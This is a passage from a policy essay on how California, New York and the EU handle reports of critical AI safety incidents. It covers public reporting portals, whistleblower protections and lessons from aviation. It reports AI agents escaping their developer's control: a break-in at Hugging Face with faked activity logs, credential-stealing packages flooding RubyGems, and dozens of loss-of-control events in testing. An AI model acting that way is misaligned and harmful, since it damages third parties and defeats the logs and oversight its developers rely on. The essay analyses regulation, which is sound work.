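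OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and its change of position attracted some suspicion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported the concern that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, said smaller competitors might find the costs harder to absorb. This objection is stronger against the monitoring and security requirements than against incident reports. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", while a short report to a state office costs very little.

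California has not yet changed its definition of critical safety incidents. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). According to LawAI, his Executive Order N-9-26 called for updating the definition to cover losses of control like the Hugging Face break-in. The resulting recommendations include widening incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

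On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted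 messages.

OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

The figure of 80, if right, suggests that a low threshold would not flood regulators. Even if all these events fell within one year, OpenAI would have filed fewer than two reports a week. Several large developers together would file more, but a modest staff could still read them. The attorney general's office learned the figure while investigating the company, which also suggests that a high threshold can leave many events unreported.

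Lawyers have found a similar gap in European Union law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. LawAI explains that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it to general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" appears to mean physical objects, so a literal reading would exclude the break-in.

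The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. OpenAI reported the break-in to EU regulators, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials. A company that reports one attack and not another may be acting in good faith, but regulators cannot rely on a definition that gives companies so much choice about what to report.

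Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill, S10731, known as RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. It would give developers 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate AI research, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would also require quarterly reports on how much of a company's AI research is automated. The bill would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, so it could cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue.

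Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that every major frontier company has had incidents in which models did things "they really weren't supposed to". The new duty would cover more than such incidents, because a developer might have to report a dangerous new ability before a model had misused it.

The weakness of this duty is the vague word "significant". Hedger's objection to vague terms in the June 2025 bill also applies here. Models improve throughout their training, so a developer could reasonably be unsure which improvement on a test of hacking skills starts the 72 hours. LawAI has suggested a more workable rule for California, which would require a developer to update the state within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeds the level in its last report. The last report would at least give the developer and the state a baseline.

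A duty to report rising risk could also discourage companies from measuring it. RAISE Act 2.0 partly addresses this by requiring state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research. Such limits are much more intrusive than a reporting rule and could make the whole bill harder to pass. If lawmakers don't pass it before New York's two-year legislative term ends in December 2026, supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

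## Whether the public should be able to report

New York copied its public reporting channel from California, so California's is the best guide to how it may work. SB 53 requires Cal OES to give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents. According to the statute's text on the legal website Counsel Stack, a report must cover the same four points as New York's form, including why the incident qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

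Cal OES invites both developers and the public to submit these reports confidentially through an online portal, which it links to from its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page gives no figures on the reports received, so it is unclear whether anyone other than a developer has used the portal.

Section 1422 of New York's law, which the New York State Senate publishes online, uses the same wording, with DIGIT as the recipient. It does not limit public reporting to New Yorkers, and it sets no separate deadline for DIGIT to open the public form. The portal DIGIT opened in November 2026 is for large developers to register, EconoTimes reported.

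### What happens to a public report

Under both laws, the state office "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public. If a member of the public sent DIGIT an accurate account of a serious incident, DIGIT could lawfully leave it unread. Neither state's reporting section requires the office to acknowledge a public report or to tell the sender what it did in response.

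"Public" here refers to who may submit a report, not who may read one. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, and California exempts them from its Public Records Act, so a journalist would have no right under either law to obtain the reports about a particular company.

Each state will instead produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. New York's must also include any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends. Both states must send their reports to the governor and the legislature. The reporting sections do not require the offices to publish them, but the exemptions from public records law do not mention them, so the public could presumably request copies. The reports cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so if DIGIT ignored every report from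 the public, its summary would describe only what developers had told it.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers if other companies had not yet fixed the same flaw, and companies may write more candidly if competitors cannot read their reports. But secrecy also makes the public channel harder to use well, because someone who learns of an incident cannot check whether the developer has already reported it, or know whether a second report would give the state anything new.

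### The case for relying on developers

The June 2025 bill provided for reports only from developers, which has advantages. A developer holds the activity logs, access records and test results that show what a model did. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) starts from the same premise and proposes that developers disclose safety-critical information to government, outside experts and each other. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also notes that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, although it calls for government bodies to check what they disclose.

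The state can also enforce a reporting duty on a developer by fining it for hiding an incident, but it could hardly fine a bystander for failing to report one. Legal duties produce most of the reports in some established systems. In MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for reporting problems with medical products, manufacturers of medical devices submit about 90 percent of reports because the law requires them to. That estimate comes from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare.

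An open channel is also likely to attract complaints about wrong answers and cancelled subscriptions, duplicate reports of the same event, and claims that nobody can verify. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can overwhelm a reporting system, and that anonymous reports are harder to follow up. Reviewing reports is expensive even when they come from companies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing compulsory reports of cyber incidents, although they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost.

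These are better arguments for sorting public reports than for refusing them. DIGIT does not have to investigate every complaint, so a clerk or a simple filter could set aside most of the irrelevant ones. It is harder to recognise the rare important report, which may come from someone who does not know the statute's vocabulary.

### What other people can add

Bommasani and colleagues wrote the California Report at Newsom's request and published it in June 2025, about three months before he signed SB 53. The report recommends "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for collecting reports of harm from products already in use. It argues that requiring reports from developers and accepting voluntary ones from users would gather the most evidence and let regulators discover kinds of harm that nobody had thought to list in advance.

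The California Report cited evidence that compliance can be low even when the law requires reporting, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Its remedies included legal protection for those who report and a focus on risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce.

It advised states to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, because some earlier systems had collected so many reports that the useful ones were lost. Agencies would then review the reports often and widen the criteria as they learned. SB 53 followed much of this advice, with a narrow definition, compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from everyone else. But the narrow definition makes the voluntary reports less useful, because users are most helpful in revealing unexpected harms, and the law covers only a few extreme events that it already lists.

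Wei and Heim give examples of why a regulator may want a second source of information. When the US road safety agency's rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave confusing answers. One company later recalled vehicles over problems it had said were not safety issues. An AI developer could similarly decide that an event did not "materially" increase catastrophic risk, and the state might never learn of the decision.

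Collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds, show what extra reporters can contribute. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 percent of such collisions involving commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, and the rest come through at least ten others. Air traffic staff contributed 7 percent of all the reports in the database, and added information to another 7 percent that duplicated reports from other sources. Duplicate reports can therefore be valuable, because two people may know different things about the same event.

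The comparison is limited because air traffic staff are trained professionals and bird strikes are easy to recognise. Members of the public are more like the patients in a hospital emergency department study that Wei and Heim also cite. Healthcare workers' reports identified new incidents most often, but reports from patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped to identify some. This supports an open channel as a supplement to developers' reports, but doesn't suggest that most of the important information would come through it.

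Few people may think of reporting to the state. In a European Commission poll, 81 percent of consumers who reported a problem with a product went to the retailer or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer and only 10 percent to a government agency. Wei and Heim conclude that AI companies may benefit from running reporting systems for their own users, which not all of them have. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services to offer such channels.

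In New York, a well-documented complaint from a customer to a developer could start the 72-hour reporting period, because the law does not specify where the facts behind the developer's reasonable belief must come from. If the customer also reported to DIGIT and the developer did not report within three days, DIGIT would have a reason to ask why. This check may be the most valuable use of the public channel, but it works only if someone at DIGIT reads the customer's report.

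### Who could fill in the form

If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice and the user ends up in hospital, the user has a serious complaint, but it is almost certainly not about a critical safety incident. Nobody has stolen the model's weights, and one injury is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. A model that gives bad advice in an ordinary conversation has probably not escaped its developer's control, and the user cannot know whether it deceived the developer.

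A user in this position can still complain to the company, go to court or submit the case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Submissions become public once the database's editors accept them, unlike reports to either state. Wei and Heim consider such databases a good first step, but found that they often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents and that industry and government have not fully supported them.

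Some outsiders could report an event that qualifies. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and disabled a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient, the hospital would know about the injury before the developer did. It could give the date and describe what happened, but it would struggle to explain why the incident qualified, because it might not know which model was responsible or whether anyone had lost control of it.

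The question about internal use would be even harder, because an outsider can rarely tell whether an attack came from a product on sale or from a model that its developer was using privately. Even Hugging Face probably could not have seen the faked activity logs that made the July 2026 break-in arguably reportable. DIGIT could reduce the problem by accepting "not known" as an answer and deciding for itself how to classify the event.

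A security researcher might notice a theft before the developer does, for example by finding a model's weights for sale online. The theft alone would not qualify, but the researcher could still report it, because neither state's reporting section penalises members of the public for mistakes. The office would have no duty to read the report.

Independent evaluators are the outsiders most likely to catch a model deceiving its developer, but Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. A researcher who reveals a flaw therefore risks a ban or legal action, and a public reporting form does not remove that risk. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for legal protection for this research.

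### Employees

Employees can see more than any of these outsiders, but they also have the most to lose by speaking. They may know that a model was in internal use, that somebody found gaps in the logs, and that managers decided not to report them.

California's law gives employees some protection, as *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains. It protects any employee who discloses what they reasonably believe to be a violation, including a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of such incidents are also protected when they warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They can take that warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

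Large developers must also give this smaller group an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update an employee who uses it every month on their response and brief their board every quarter. A member of the public who writes to Cal OES has no right to updates.

The law's protections have significant gaps. It is uncertain how many employees belong to the smaller group, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI points out that a danger to 49 people would fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but an employee can also sue for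 damages.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause. An earlier draft had one, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI by the think tank CSIS, found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it examined and named RAISE as an exception.

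New York workers still have the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's in two ways. According to LawAI, it covers contractors, and it protects people who warn of a serious danger to public health or safety even if the danger threatens only one person. The missing clause therefore matters less for people who work in New York. But the general law may do little for employees of the many AI companies based in California, whose employment contracts usually fall under California law.

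In September 2026, without waiting for the RAISE Act to take effect, Attorney General Letitia James's office asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anyone with relevant inside knowledge can submit a tip through the office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. Tips can cover more than DIGIT's form does, because they don't have to describe a critical safety incident and can concern, for example, weak data security, fraud or hacking.

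The portal belongs to the office that sues companies, so it is better suited to punishing violations than to learning from mistakes. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely do both well, because people are less willing to describe an error if doing so could lead to a penalty. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet might hesitate to tell an office that could sue their employer.

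American aviation has a separate system for such cases. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes details that identify the people involved, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports, which regularly lead to hazard warnings and have revealed information that was not available elsewhere.

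Copying the design does not guarantee the same result. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be easier to persuade. Competition discourages these companies from sharing information. Their staff also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.
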